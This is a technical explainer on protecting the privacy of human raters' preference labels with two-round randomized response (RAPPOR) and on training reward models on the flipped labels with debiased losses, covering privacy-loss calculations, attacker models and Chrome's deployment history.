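# Longitudinal local differential privacy for human preference labels: two rounds of randomized response and reward model training

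## Raters, preference labels and randomized response

Longitudinal local differential privacy is a family of methods for collecting answers from the same people repeatedly while limiting what the answers together reveal about any one person. Each person's device randomizes the answer before sending it, so the collector never receives the original. *RAPPOR* (Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova, 2014) describes the best-known method, which uses two rounds of random flipping. Google had begun using it to collect software statistics from its Chrome browser. The same idea could protect people who compare AI responses. Their choices train the models that developers use to steer chatbots, and some of those choices reveal the rater's beliefs.

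### How comparisons become a reward model

Developers usually cannot write down a formula for a good answer, so they ask people to compare answers. They take a prompt from an existing collection and have a language model generate two responses to it. A person, called the rater, picks the better one. The prompt and its two candidate responses form an item, and the rater's binary answer is a preference label. In *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) give the example of a summarization dataset that OpenAI used, where the prompt is a public Reddit post, a model writes the candidate summaries, and annotators mark the one they prefer.

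The labels then train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. To connect scores with choices, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model. If responses A and B have rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, then

$$\Pr[\text{rater prefers } A] = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}},$$

where σ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference counts, so adding 10 to both scores changes nothing. The model also leaves room for honest disagreement: two careful raters will often split on a close pair.

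The developer trains the model by finding the parameters that make the recorded labels most probable, which means minimizing the sum of $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over all items. A label that contradicts the current scores produces a large loss and a large correction, so randomly flipped labels are a problem for training. Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, study a simplified case in which a fixed network turns each response into a list of numbers and training adjusts only the weights of the final linear layer.

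Finally, the developer trains the language model to produce responses that score well, often with proximal policy optimization (PPO). A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the labels.

### What a label gives away, and to whom

Most preference labels reveal little about the rater. But suppose a prompt asks whether a country should admit more refugees, and one response argues for admitting more while the other argues for tighter limits, both fluent and equally accurate. A rater who picks the second has probably disclosed something about their politics, though they may have liked the tone or followed the company's guidelines. Jiang and colleagues name harassment and employment discrimination as possible consequences of mishandling such labels, and either could happen even when the inference about the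 rater's politics is uncertain.

The company that collects the labels is the most obvious party that could learn them. It may store them with the rater's account details, where any employee with enough access can read both. Erlingsson and colleagues consider an insider who can see every report the hardest attacker to stop, but they also consider this attack the hardest to carry out.

An intruder could get the same records from a labelling vendor. Mercor recruits experts to produce training data for customers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, Nolan (2026) reports that the company confirmed a breach in spring 2026. Attackers had planted malicious code in LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects applications to AI services, and Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected. An extortion group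 then claimed to hold up to four terabytes of Mercor's data. It was unconfirmed whether this included customers' datasets, and Nolan does not mention preference labels. The Jerusalem Post later reported at least seven lawsuits against Mercor, one alleging that it exposed recorded job interviews, facial biometrics and screenshots of workers' computers. Mercor denies wrongdoing.

Someone who only studies the trained model has a harder job, and how much harder depends on the training method. In *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2024) tested whether an attacker could tell if a given prompt, with its preferred and rejected responses, had been in the training data. They measured success by AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The attack reached 0.93 against a 7-billion-parameter model trained with DPO on Stack Exchange answers, but 0.52 against the same model trained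 with PPO. On an easier task, writing positive film reviews, the DPO figure fell to 0.56. With PPO the labels reach the language model only through the reward model, which seems to obscure them considerably. The attack does not identify raters, and Feng and colleagues did not try it on the reward model itself, which is closer to the labels. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) treats every evaluation by a reward model as a small leak about its training data, with the leaks accumulating over a deployment.

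There is also group-level evidence about beliefs. Qi, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, fine-tuned a language model on averaged regional answers to the World Values Survey, which asks about religion, politics and gender roles. An attacker with the model's weights was likely to identify the region a record came from.

### Measuring privacy loss

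Differential privacy puts a number on this kind of leak. Take a randomizer R that receives a true label and outputs a report. It satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for any two possible labels y and y′ and any set S of reports,

$$\Pr[R(y) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[R(y') \in S].$$

At ε = 0, the report has the same distribution whichever label is true, so it is perfectly private but useless. As ε grows, the report can reveal more about the true label. By Bayes' rule, the inequality implies that seeing the report can multiply or divide an observer's prior odds that the rater prefers A by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, whatever those odds were. Jiang and colleagues prove this for preference labels, for any observer and any method of analysis.

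The parties covered by the limit depend on where the noise is added. Under local differential privacy, the randomizer runs on the rater's side before anyone else receives the label, so the company, the intruder and the person studying the model all work from noisy labels. Under central differential privacy, a trusted party holds the true labels and randomizes what it publishes, such as the finished model. The inequality then compares the outputs of the whole training procedure on two datasets that differ in one record. The limit applies to anyone who sees only the model, but an intruder who copies the dataset gets every true label.

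Label differential privacy protects only the label, whereas ordinary differential privacy protects the whole record, including the prompt and responses. The label version compares records that differ only in the label and assumes that the attacker already knows the text. This is suitable for public prompts and machine-written responses, but not for a prompt from a user's own conversation about an illness, because flipping the label hides none of the text.

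A developer can combine local and label differential privacy, which is a natural choice for preference labels. The combined guarantee covers only the reporting channel, so monitoring software that takes a screenshot as the rater clicks can still expose the true label.

### One label, flipped at random

The oldest local method is randomized response, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 for surveys on sensitive topics. In a version that Erlingsson and colleagues describe, the respondent secretly tosses a coin and tells the truth on tails. On heads, the respondent tosses again and lets the second coin choose the answer. The truth therefore goes out with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 75%. That figure is the keep probability, p, and for a binary label it fixes the privacy loss:

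$$p = \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}, \qquad \varepsilon = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With p = 0.75 the ratio is 3, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.10.

Return to the refugee item, and suppose the company starts with no idea which response the rater prefers, a 50:50 prior. A report arrives in favour of tighter limits. Such a report has probability 0.75 if the rater really chose that response and 0.25 if not, so the company's belief becomes

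$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.75}{0.5 \times 0.75 + 0.5 \times 0.25} = 0.75.$$

The opposite report would have moved it to 25%. No analysis of that one report can get the company past 75:25. An observer who started at 90:10, perhaps from reading the rater's social media posts, would move to 27:1 (96%) or 3:1 (75%), depending on the report.

| ε | Keep probability, and the most a 50:50 prior can reach | The most a 90:10 prior can reach |
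|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 90.9% |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 93.7% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 96.1% |
| ln 3 ≈ 1.10 | 75.0% | 96.4% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 98.5% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 99.8% |

When ε is larger than the last value in the table, randomized response gives almost no protection. Qi and colleagues calculate that at ε = 9, on survey questions with four options, it would change fewer than one of their 1,500 training labels on average.

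Group statistics can still be estimated from the noisy labels because the flip probability, here 0.25, is public. If 60% of raters truly prefer A, 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 55% of the reports will favour A on average. Subtracting 0.25 and doubling the result recovers the 60%. Reward model training needs a similar correction, which a debiased loss provides.

### Reusing a report and asking again

Under the post-processing rule, no computation on a report can increase its privacy loss, provided the computation has no other access to the true label or the random draws. A reward model trained on reports with ε = ln 3 therefore reveals no more about any one label than that label's report did. The same is true of a language model trained with that reward model, however many questions people ask it.

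Sequential composition applies to new reports about a label. If one report has privacy loss a and another has privacy loss b, the two together have a loss of at most a + b. For example, suppose two independent reports each have a privacy loss of ln 3. If they agree, each multiplies the odds by 3, which moves a 50:50 prior to 90:10. If they disagree, their effects cancel and the prior stays at 50:50.

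An observer who sees many noisy reports of the same answer can recover the truth by counting them, which is called the averaging attack. Erlingsson and colleagues give the example of a respondent who answers the same question 100 times under the two-coin scheme and reports "yes" 75 times. The odds in favour of a true "yes" are then 3⁵⁰ to 1, so the chance that the true answer was "no" is about 1.4 × 10⁻²⁴. The composition bound for 100 reports is about 110, far too large to usefully limit what the observer can learn.

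### Labels that anyone could guess

Randomized response cannot hide a label that observers can already guess from the items being compared. Suppose one of two summaries is clear and the other is gibberish. Any observer will put the odds at about 99:1 that the rater chose the clear one, and a report at ε = ln 3 can lower that belief to no less than 97% or raise it to no more than 99.7%.

*Does Label Differential Privacy Prevent Label Inference Attacks?* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) proves that label differential privacy does not guarantee a ceiling below 100% on an attacker's accuracy at any ε above zero. In one of its experiments on pictures of handwritten digits, an attacker recovered 96.2% of the training labels by running a model trained at ε = 0.1 on the pictures it was trained on. Anyone can read a digit from its picture, so this result does not show that label differential privacy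 failed.

The guarantee limits how much better an attacker can guess a label than they could from the text or picture alone. Wu and colleagues bound this advantage by $1 - 2/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$, which is 5 percentage points at ε = 0.1 and 50 at ε = ln 3. For a single binary label under randomized response, the bound at ε = ln 3 is loose, because an attacker can gain at most 25 points, from 50% to 75%.

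Jiang and colleagues apply the same reasoning to preference data. Their attack uses the trained model's scores to guess which response the rater preferred, and they compare its guesses with those from a model that has seen no labels. On three datasets, their measure of the extra advantage was 7.4 to 9.8 for ordinary DPO and 0.7 to 1.2 after randomized response at ε = 1. They present the attack as a sanity check on the formal guarantee, and a stronger attack might gain a larger advantage.

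*Antipodes of Label Differential Privacy* (2021) distinguishes tasks where the features determine the label from tasks where some uncertainty remains, for instance because a person makes a choice. The gibberish summary is close to the first kind. The refugee item is much closer to the second, and a report on it can add a lot to what an observer knows. Even for such items, differential privacy does not prevent inference from group patterns. If a reward model shows that raters from one region mostly favour tighter limits, an observer can guess the view of someone from that region who never rated anything.

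### Two kinds of repetition

Raters work for weeks or months, so they usually submit more than one report. A company may show a rater the same item twice, for example to check consistency. If the rater's device draws fresh noise each time, the privacy losses add up and the averaging attack applies. RAPPOR stores the first randomized label and builds every later report from it, which works as long as the rater's true answer stays the same.

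A rater also judges many different items, each perhaps only once. Each label then has item-level privacy, with its own ε of ln 3. But one rater's fifty judgements on immigration may all express a single opinion, so an observer can average across them much as across repeated reports. Qi and colleagues put the worst case for a respondent with n records at n times the ε of one label. For a rater with 1,000 items at ln 3, that is about 1,100, which provides no protection at the level of the rater. Storing each randomized label for reuse doesn't help, because no item is repeated.

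## How the two rounds of random flipping work

Two-round randomized response protects against the averaging attack, in which an attacker infers a person's true answer from many reports that each carry fresh noise. In an example from Erlingsson and colleagues, 75 of 100 reports are "yes". The 25 "no" reports cancel 25 of the "yes" reports, and the remaining 50 give odds of 3⁵⁰ to 1 that the true answer is "yes".

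A collector needs far fewer than 100 reports to infer the true answer with high confidence. If each report keeps the true answer with probability 0.75, the majority of five reports is correct 90% of the time. This rises to 97% with 11 reports and above 99% with 21.

### How much repeated reports reveal

Apple adds fresh noise to the statistics it collects from iPhones and Macs, without storing and reusing randomized answers. In *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, the blogger Ted puts Apple's privacy loss at 4 per user per day for emoji statistics and 16 for newly typed words. Over 30 days, the composition bound for the emoji statistics alone is 120. Apple also strips identifiers and shuffles the reports, which makes it harder to link reports from the same person.

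A composition bound is an upper limit on privacy loss, so a real attacker may learn less than it allows. *Revealing the True Cost of Locally Differentially Private Protocols* (Arcolezi, 2023) introduces LDP-Auditor, a tool that estimates the loss by simulating an attack. It runs a randomizer a million times on each of two possible true answers, and an attacker guesses the true answer from each output. It then divides how often the attacker guesses an answer when it is true by how often the attacker guesses it when it is false. The logarithm of that ratio, after an allowance for sampling error, is a lower bound on the randomizer's privacy loss. With a million runs per answer, this lower bound cannot exceed 12.025, even if the attacker is always right.

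When answers are collected repeatedly, the attacker counts how often each possible answer appears and picks the most common one. Arcolezi tried this on 5 to 500 reports, with a privacy loss (ε) of 0.25 to 1 per report. At 0.25, no protocol reached the ceiling even after 500 reports. With at least 250 reports at 0.75 or more, every protocol with a pure ε guarantee reached it except generalized randomized response, the version for questions with any number of options. The exception seems to come from long lists of options. With 100 options and ε = 0.75, generalized randomized response sends the true answer only about 2% of the time, so the attacker mostly sees false answers. A preference label has two options, and on two-option questions generalized randomized response came closest to its theoretical limit.

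Arcolezi was surprised that the measured losses fell so far below the composition bound. The gap is easy to explain for a binary answer, and it does not mean the answer is well protected. With 500 reports at ε = 0.25, the bound is 125, but the loss reaches that only if all 500 reports agree, which practically never happens. An attacker who takes a majority vote over 500 typical reports gets the answer right about 99.75% of the time, which corresponds to a measured loss of about 6.

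### From a click to a report

RAPPOR avoids this by randomizing the true answer once and using the result in its place from then on. Its full version handles text such as web addresses, but the procedure for one preference label is short. Suppose the rater sees the refugee item and prefers the response arguing for tighter limits.

1. The rater clicks, and the device now holds the true answer.
2. The device keeps that answer with probability p₁ and otherwise switches it to the other response. This is the permanent randomized response.
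3. The device stores the result and never repeats step 2 for this answer. Storing a randomized answer for reuse is called memoization.
4. Whenever the company requests the label, the device starts from the stored answer, keeps it with probability p₂ and otherwise switches it, then sends the result. This is the instantaneous randomized response, and the device draws it afresh for every report.

The company never sees the true answer or the stored one. Suppose step 2 switches the rater's answer to "admit more refugees", and p₂ is 0.75. After 100 reports, the company will have about 75 for admitting more and 25 for tighter limits. Using the same calculation as before, it gets odds of 3⁵⁰ to 1 that the stored answer is "admit more refugees". But if p₁ is also 0.75, the odds that the rater really prefers that answer are only 3 to 1, and in this example the rater prefers tighter limits.

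Erlingsson and colleagues describe the permanent round with a different parameter, f, which is the share of answers that the device replaces with a fair coin toss. Half of those tosses match the true answer, so p₁ = 1 − f/2. At p₁ = 0.75, f is 0.5, so half of all raters have a stored answer that came from a coin toss and carries no information about them. The company cannot identify these raters by any analysis.

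The flip has to be able to turn each answer into the other. When Google announced RAPPOR in *Learning Statistics with Privacy, aided by the Flip of a Coin* (2014), it explained the idea with a simpler scheme that changes answers in only one direction. You ask your online friends whether they are dogs, and each friend tosses a coin, tells the truth on heads and says "yes" on tails. A "yes" is deniable, but a "no" can only come from a friend who is not a dog, so the scheme has no finite ε. That may be acceptable when only one answer is embarrassing, but a rater could want to hide either view on refugees.

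The instantaneous round can also flip 1s and 0s at different rates. RAPPOR sends a 1 with probability q if the stored bit is 1 and with probability p if the stored bit is 0, and q need not equal 1 − p. For preference labels, the order of the two responses is arbitrary, so there is no reason to protect one choice better than the other. Setting q = p₂ and p = 1 − p₂ protects both equally.

### The extra factor in RAPPOR's formula

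Anyone who looks up RAPPOR's long-run privacy loss will find

$$\varepsilon_\infty = 2h \ln\left(\frac{1-\tfrac12 f}{\tfrac12 f}\right).$$

The logarithm is ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)), as in ordinary randomized response. The factor 2h comes from the way RAPPOR encodes text. Google could not list every possible homepage in advance, so each browser runs its homepage through h hash functions, which are fixed rules that turn text into a position in a row of bits called a Bloom filter. The browser sets the bits at those positions to 1, leaves the rest at 0, and randomizes every bit separately.

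In the worst case, two homepages share no positions, so changing from one to the other turns h bits off and another h bits on. An observer sees 2h separately randomized bits, and each can shift the odds between the two homepages by a factor of p₁/(1 − p₁).

A preference label fits in a single bit, with 1 for response A and 0 for response B. Changing the true answer changes that bit and nothing else, so the factor disappears:

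$$\varepsilon_\infty = \ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}.$$

Setting h = 1 in the published formula gives twice this result, because Erlingsson and colleagues give every category its own bit even when there are only two. For example, they encode a client's gender with one bit for male and one for female. At p₁ = 0.75, the published formula with h = 1 gives 2.20, while the single-bit formula gives 1.10. A developer who used the published formula to get a limit of ln 3 would lower p₁ to 0.634, adding much more noise than the guarantee requires.

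### The loss from one report and from many

A single report has been through both rounds. It matches the true answer if neither round switched it, or if both did and the second switch undid the first. The combined keep probability is therefore

$$P = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2).$$

Arcolezi, Couchot and colleagues (2021), in *Improving the utility of locally differentially private protocols*, derive the same expression as part of a version for any number of options. At p₁ = p₂ = 0.75, it comes to 0.5625 + 0.0625 = 0.625. The privacy loss from one report follows as for any randomized response:

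$$\varepsilon_1 = \ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \ln\frac{0.625}{0.375} \approx 0.51.$$

The combined probability P satisfies 2P − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1). The factor 2p − 1 is 1 when a round never switches the answer and 0 when the round is a coin toss. If p is 0.75 in both rounds, each round preserves half of the signal, so a report carries a quarter of it.

With several reports, the loss depends on the fact that they all start from one stored answer. Suppose the company receives k reports and all of them favour A. If the rater really prefers A, there are two ways this could have happened. The stored answer may be A, with probability p₁, and then all k reports kept it, with probability p₂ᵏ. Or the stored answer may be B, with probability 1 − p₁, and all k reports switched it. If the rater really prefers B, p₁ and 1 − p₁ trade places. Dividing the total probability in the first case by the total in the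 second gives the odds ratio:

$$e^{\varepsilon_k} = \frac{p_1p_2^k + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)^k}{(1-p_1)p_2^k + p_1(1-p_2)^k}.$$

As k grows, (1 − p₂)ᵏ becomes negligible compared with p₂ᵏ, so the p₂ᵏ terms cancel and the ratio approaches p₁/(1 − p₁). The table compares this with one round of fresh noise, where each report has a keep probability of 0.75. The percentages are the company's belief that the rater prefers A, starting from 50:50.

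| Reports, all favouring A | Loss, two rounds at 0.75 | Belief, two rounds | Loss, fresh noise at 0.75 | Belief, fresh noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 62.5% | 1.10 | 75.0% |
| 2 | 0.85 | 70.0% | 2.20 | 90.0% |
| 3 | 1.01 | 73.2% | 3.30 | 96.4% |
| 5 | 1.09 | 74.8% | 5.49 | 99.6% |
| 10 | 1.10 | 75.0% | 10.99 | 99.998% |

The comparison is slightly unfair because the individual reports under fresh noise are less noisy. Lowering fresh noise's keep probability to 0.625 would make the first rows match at 0.51, but its privacy loss would still grow by 0.51 with every report and pass ln 3 on the third.

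Erlingsson and colleagues did not give a figure for the loss after n reports. They wrote that it depends on how effectively an attacker can learn the stored answer, and proved only that it stays below ε∞. For a single bit with symmetric flips, the loss can be calculated without assumptions about the attacker. One report for B cancels one report for A, so the odds depend only on the difference between the two counts. That difference is largest when all k reports agree, so the formula above gives the exact worst case for k reports. Mixed reports reveal less. For example, three for A and one for B reveal as much as two for A.

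### What each round is for

The permanent round limits how much repeated reports can reveal. Without it (p₁ = 1), the stored answer is the true answer, the instantaneous round adds fresh noise for each report, and the averaging attack works again. The limit also depends on the device storing the permanent round's result. If the device repeated that round for each report, all the noise would be fresh and the averaging attack would still work.

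Reusing the stored answer protects against averaging attacks, as Erlingsson and colleagues say. Arcolezi and colleagues disagree, writing that the second randomization is "a *must*" for avoiding them. But if a device skipped the instantaneous round and sent its stored answer every time, the company would receive the same answer 100 times and learn nothing from the last 99. Its belief would stay at 75%, where it was after the first report.

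The instantaneous round has two other purposes, one of which is to reduce what the early reports reveal. With p₁ fixed at 0.75, a developer can set p₂ to 0.55, which lowers the privacy loss from one report to 0.1. Ten reports that all agree then have a combined loss of 0.80, whereas two agreeing reports exceed that when p₂ is 0.75. The loss approaches ln 3 in both cases, but much more slowly when p₂ is 0.55. The lower p₂ also makes the signal in each label much weaker, so training a reward model takes more data.

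The second round is also meant to prevent tracking. Chrome's reports carried no name or account number, and Google did not want them to be linkable to one another. But a stored row of 128 randomized bits is almost certainly unique to one browser. If the browser sent that row unchanged every day, anyone who saw the reports could use it to follow the browser over time without decoding anything. The second round makes the row harder to recognize by adding fresh noise to each report. With both rounds at 0.75 per bit, two reports from the same browser about the same homepage match on about 80 of 128 bits, and reports from two unrelated browsers match on about 68. These counts vary by five or six bits by chance, so one pair of reports is not enough to pick a browser out of millions. A long series of reports already known to come from the same browser would still expose the stored row.

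This second job matters less for preference labels. A rater's stored answers to 40 items could identify them, because there are about a trillion possible combinations, while a single stored bit only divides raters into two groups. But a labelling company normally knows which account sent each label, since it has to pay the rater. The instantaneous round therefore has no anonymity to protect unless the company sets up a separate anonymous channel for the labels.

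A developer can sometimes leave out the instantaneous round. Erlingsson and colleagues call this version One-time RAPPOR and recommend it when the client ensures that it reports only once. It suits a company that shows each item to a rater once and keeps the report, because the company can reuse the saved report in any number of training runs without further privacy loss. Two rounds are useful if the company shows items again or if the device may have to answer several requests for the same label.

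### Three attackers

Erlingsson and colleagues describe three attackers, who differ in how many reports they can collect. The weakest sees one report from each person, like an eavesdropper with brief access to the network. ε₁, which is 0.51 in the running example, limits how much this attacker can learn. If the attacker initially thinks a rater's two possible labels are equally likely, seeing the report can raise the probability of either label to at most 62.5%.

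A windowed attacker, such as an employee who can open the last month's log, sees one person's reports over a limited period. The paper's guarantee for this case is ε∞, the same as for unlimited access. The k-report formula is more precise. If the log holds two reports about the refugee item, the privacy loss is at most 0.85.

The strongest attacker is the company itself, or an intruder who copies its whole database. This attacker has every report that anyone ever sends and eventually learns the stored answer with certainty. The limit is still ε∞, because all the remaining uncertainty comes from the permanent round, which took place on the device, and the reports don't reveal whether that round flipped the true answer.

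None of these attackers can change how the collection works, but the company can. Erlingsson and colleagues point out that an operator who gets people to take part in the same collection more than once obtains several permanent responses from each person, which partly defeats the purpose of storing them. This can also happen by accident. If a rater sees the refugee item on a laptop and later on a phone, the two devices can randomize the same true answer independently, which raises the limit for the pair from ln 3 to 2 ln 3, or from 75% to 90%. Reinstalling the labelling software would do the same if it erased the stored answers. They suggest tying the permanent response to the account, so that all of a person's devices share it. The rater has to trust the company to do this and not to send the true answer to its own servers for synchronization.

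### RAPPOR in Chrome

Google tested RAPPOR in Chrome to investigate malicious software that changes people's browser settings, such as the homepage, without permission. To find out which sites were behind this, Google needed to know which homepages were common without learning any particular person's. Erlingsson and colleagues report that Google collected data daily from about 14 million users who had agreed to send usage statistics.

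For homepages, they used 128 bits, two hash functions, f = 0.75, q = 0.75 and p = 0.5, which gave a privacy loss of 0.53 for one report. They do not state the long-run limit on the loss for these settings, but their formula gives 2.04. With that much noise, the analysis could detect a homepage only if it appeared in more than about 14,000 browsers. They tested 8,616 candidate addresses and found statistical support for fewer than 0.5% of them, though these accounted for about 85% of all homepages. The results included 31 domains they had not expected.

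Chrome's later settings were less private. A configuration file from Chromium (2015), the open-source project behind the browser, describes a "normal" noise level as suitable for most fields. This level corresponds to p₁ = p₂ = 0.75 for each bit, as in the running example. But these metrics used two hash functions, so the factor 2h applies and the losses are four times as large as for a single bit: 2.04 for one report and 4.39 in the long run. One report at the normal level could therefore reveal as much as an unlimited number of reports in the published homepage study. For metrics with few reports, Chromium also offered a "sparse" level with less noise, where the long-run limit comes to 7.78. Developers needed approval from Chrome's privacy team to use it.

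These limits apply to one value of one metric, and privacy losses on different metrics add up. In *Differential Privacy in the Industry*, a talk at a 2019 statistics conference, Ilya Mironov says that RAPPOR supported more than 200 metrics in Chrome and gives its dates as 2014 to 2019. He had recently left Google for Facebook, according to Amstat News' *Summary of JSM 2019 Session on Formal Privacy*. The two main challenges he named were privacy loss over time, which the stored answer was meant to limit, and accuracy. The error in a count grows with the square root of the number of reports, so rare values stay hidden in the noise unless the population is very large. At ε = ln 3, Erlingsson and colleagues estimate that finding a value held by 1% of people takes a million reports, and that finding one held by 0.1% takes 100 million.

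Google phased out RAPPOR gradually. In July 2018, Kochi (2018), in *Remove RAPPOR stat collecting code*, deleted RAPPOR collection for two web features because Chrome was measuring them with another system, UKM, instead. Chromium marks several other metrics as obsolete and refers developers to alternative data sources. Ted now lists RAPPOR in Chrome as deprecated. Neither Mironov nor Kochi says that the privacy guarantee had failed. But Google, which invented the method, eventually stopped using it despite receiving millions of reports a day, and few labelling projects will ever have that many raters.

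### The answer has to stay the same

All of these limits assume one true answer to randomize. Erlingsson and colleagues say that memoization is fully effective only if the true value never changes or if successive values are uncorrelated. A person's homepage comes close to meeting the first condition, since most people rarely change it.

Their extreme counterexample is a daily report of one's age in days. The true value changes every day, so the device never reuses a stored answer and draws a new permanent response each time. But all the values follow from the date of birth, so the collector can shift each report by the number of days that have passed and average them as if they were repeated reports of the same value. The stored answers give no protection, even though the device has followed the procedure correctly.

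For values that change quickly, Erlingsson and colleagues suggest stopping after a fixed number of reports, or dividing ε∞ into small portions and using one for each report. In RAPPOR, the second option means moving q closer to p with each report, until reports hardly depend on the stored answer and are nearly useless to the collector.

Preference labels can break the assumption in two ways. Raters sometimes choose differently when they see an item again, and their answers to different items can be correlated.

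## Fitting a reward model to labels flipped twice

Even if a rater's answers never change, random flips distort what a reward model learns from them. A developer who knows the flip probabilities can correct the distortion only on average, and has to collect more labels to offset the remaining noise.

### Why ordinary training underestimates preferences

Write Δ for the difference in reward between responses A and B, so that a rater prefers A with probability σ(Δ). If randomized response keeps each label with probability p, a report favours A with probability

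$$q = (2p-1)\,\sigma(\Delta) + (1-p).$$

Flipping the labels pulls every preference toward 50:50. The table shows how often the reported labels favour A and, in brackets, the reward difference that ordinary training would infer from them.

| True reward difference | True preference for A | After one round at 0.75 | After two rounds at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 61.6% (0.47) | 55.8% (0.23) |
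| 3 | 95.3% | 72.6% (0.98) | 61.3% (0.46) |
| Unlimited | 100% | 75.0% (1.10) | 62.5% (0.51) |

The inferred reward difference cannot exceed the privacy loss of one report, however strongly raters agree. That limit is 1.10 for one round and 0.51 for two. Small differences are multiplied by about 2p − 1, and large ones shrink proportionally more. Chowdhury and colleagues prove the weaker result that the log-odds of the randomized label are at most p times the true log-odds.

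If every difference in reward shrank by the same factor, the ranking of responses would stay the same and the damage would be small. Developers usually penalize the language model for moving far from its starting point. Halving every reward has the same effect as doubling that penalty, so developers could easily undo it by halving the penalty.

Uneven shrinkage is harder to repair. Suppose A scores 2 points higher than B and B scores 2 points higher than C, so A scores 4 points higher than C. After one round that keeps each label with probability 0.75, the reports imply score differences of 0.80, 0.80 and 1.05. The first two add up to 1.60, so no set of scores fits all three comparisons. Ordinary training produces compromise scores that depend on which pairs the raters saw.

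Jiang and colleagues argue against using randomized response with DPO partly because it introduces bias. Their method, PrivDPO, randomly rescales each example's loss while keeping the gradient correct on average. However, the bias arises only when a developer trains on flipped labels as if they were true. Changing the loss function also removes it, so the raters' devices can keep using randomized response.

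### Building the flips into the likelihood

Chowdhury and colleagues analyse two such loss functions for their linear reward model, in which a response with features φ has reward θ·φ, where θ is a vector of weights. The reward difference for an item is Δ = θ·x, where x = φ_A − φ_B is the difference in features. They assume that φ and θ have lengths at most L and B, so |Δ| is at most 2LB.

The first estimator replaces σ(Δ) in the usual likelihood with the flipped probability q, then finds the weights that make the reports most probable. A label that strongly contradicts the current scores is probably a flip, so it causes almost no correction, whereas under the usual likelihood it would cause a large one.

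This behaviour is sensible, but it means the loss no longer curves upward everywhere, so the usual proof that its minimum lies near the true weights fails. Chowdhury and colleagues could prove an error bound for this estimator only when ε > 2LB, that is, when the privacy loss exceeds the largest possible reward difference. If some preferences are as strong as 95:5, ε must be about 3 or more, and randomized response then flips fewer than 5% of labels. At the two-round privacy loss of 0.51, the bound would apply only if no preference were stronger than 62.5:37.5.

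### The debiased loss

Their second estimator works for every ε above zero. Let ℓ(A) be the ordinary loss if the label is A, and ℓ(B) the loss if it is B. When the report says A, the debiased loss is

$$p\,\ell(A) - (1-p)\,\ell(B),$$

and when the report says B, the two letters trade places. The subtraction cancels the average effect of the flips. To see this, let g be the gradient that the true label would give and g′ the gradient from the opposite label. The report is true with probability p and false with probability 1 − p, so the expected gradient is

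$$p\,[\,p\,g-(1-p)\,g'\,] + (1-p)\,[\,p\,g'-(1-p)\,g\,] = (2p-1)\,g.$$

The g′ terms cancel, so the gradient points in the right direction but its length is multiplied by 2p − 1. Dividing the loss by 2p − 1 restores the length.

The derivation only requires that each report matches the true label with the same known probability, whichever label is true. Reports from the two-round scheme meet this condition, with the combined keep probability P replacing p. Since 2P − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1), the average gradient is a quarter of its true length when p₁ and p₂ are both 0.75.

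Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, write the same correction in a form that is easier to program. They code a report for A as 1 and a report for B as 0, subtract 1 − P, divide by 2P − 1, and use the result as the label in the ordinary logistic loss. The corrected labels are 1.5 and −0.5 for one round at 0.75, and 2.5 and −1.5 for two rounds. If the true label is 1, the two-round corrected label averages 0.625 × 2.5 − 0.375 × 1.5 = 1.

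The developer has to correct for both rounds. Software that corrected only for the instantaneous round would use the weights 1.5 and −0.5, which on average recover the stored answer, but the permanent round would still shrink the model's preferences.

The debiased loss on an item is ln(1 + e^Δ) − ŷΔ, where ŷ is the corrected label. Changing ŷ changes the slope of the loss but not its curvature, so the loss stays convex at every ε above zero and needs no threshold.

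Because of the tilt, the loss on an item with ŷ = 2.5 falls without limit as Δ grows. Chowdhury and colleagues cap the length of the weights, and in their model many items share a few weights, so the extreme labels average out. A large neural network that can memorize individual items might push some scores to extremes unless the developer caps the rewards or stops training early. The likelihood with flips built in avoids this problem because its loss on a two-round report can't fall below −ln 0.625, or 0.47.

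### How the error grows with privacy

With n labels and d weights, Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the debiased loss gives, with high probability, an error of at most about

$$\frac{C}{\gamma}\cdot\frac{1}{2p-1}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

leaving out minor terms. The error here is roughly the root-mean-square mistake in the reward differences of the collected items. C is an unspecified constant, and γ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the allowed range of reward differences. If differences can reach 3, 1/γ is about 22. The bound is therefore a guide to how the error changes with privacy and sample size, and a poor guide to how large it will be.

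They also prove a lower bound for every method that satisfies ε-label differential privacy in the local model. For large n, its expected squared error is at least of the order

$$\frac{d}{n} + \frac{d}{(e^\varepsilon-1)^2\,n}.$$

The first term is present even without privacy. The second is the error that privacy adds, and no other randomizer or loss function can avoid it. The two bounds depend on n, d and ε in the same way, but differ by a factor that grows exponentially with the range of rewards.

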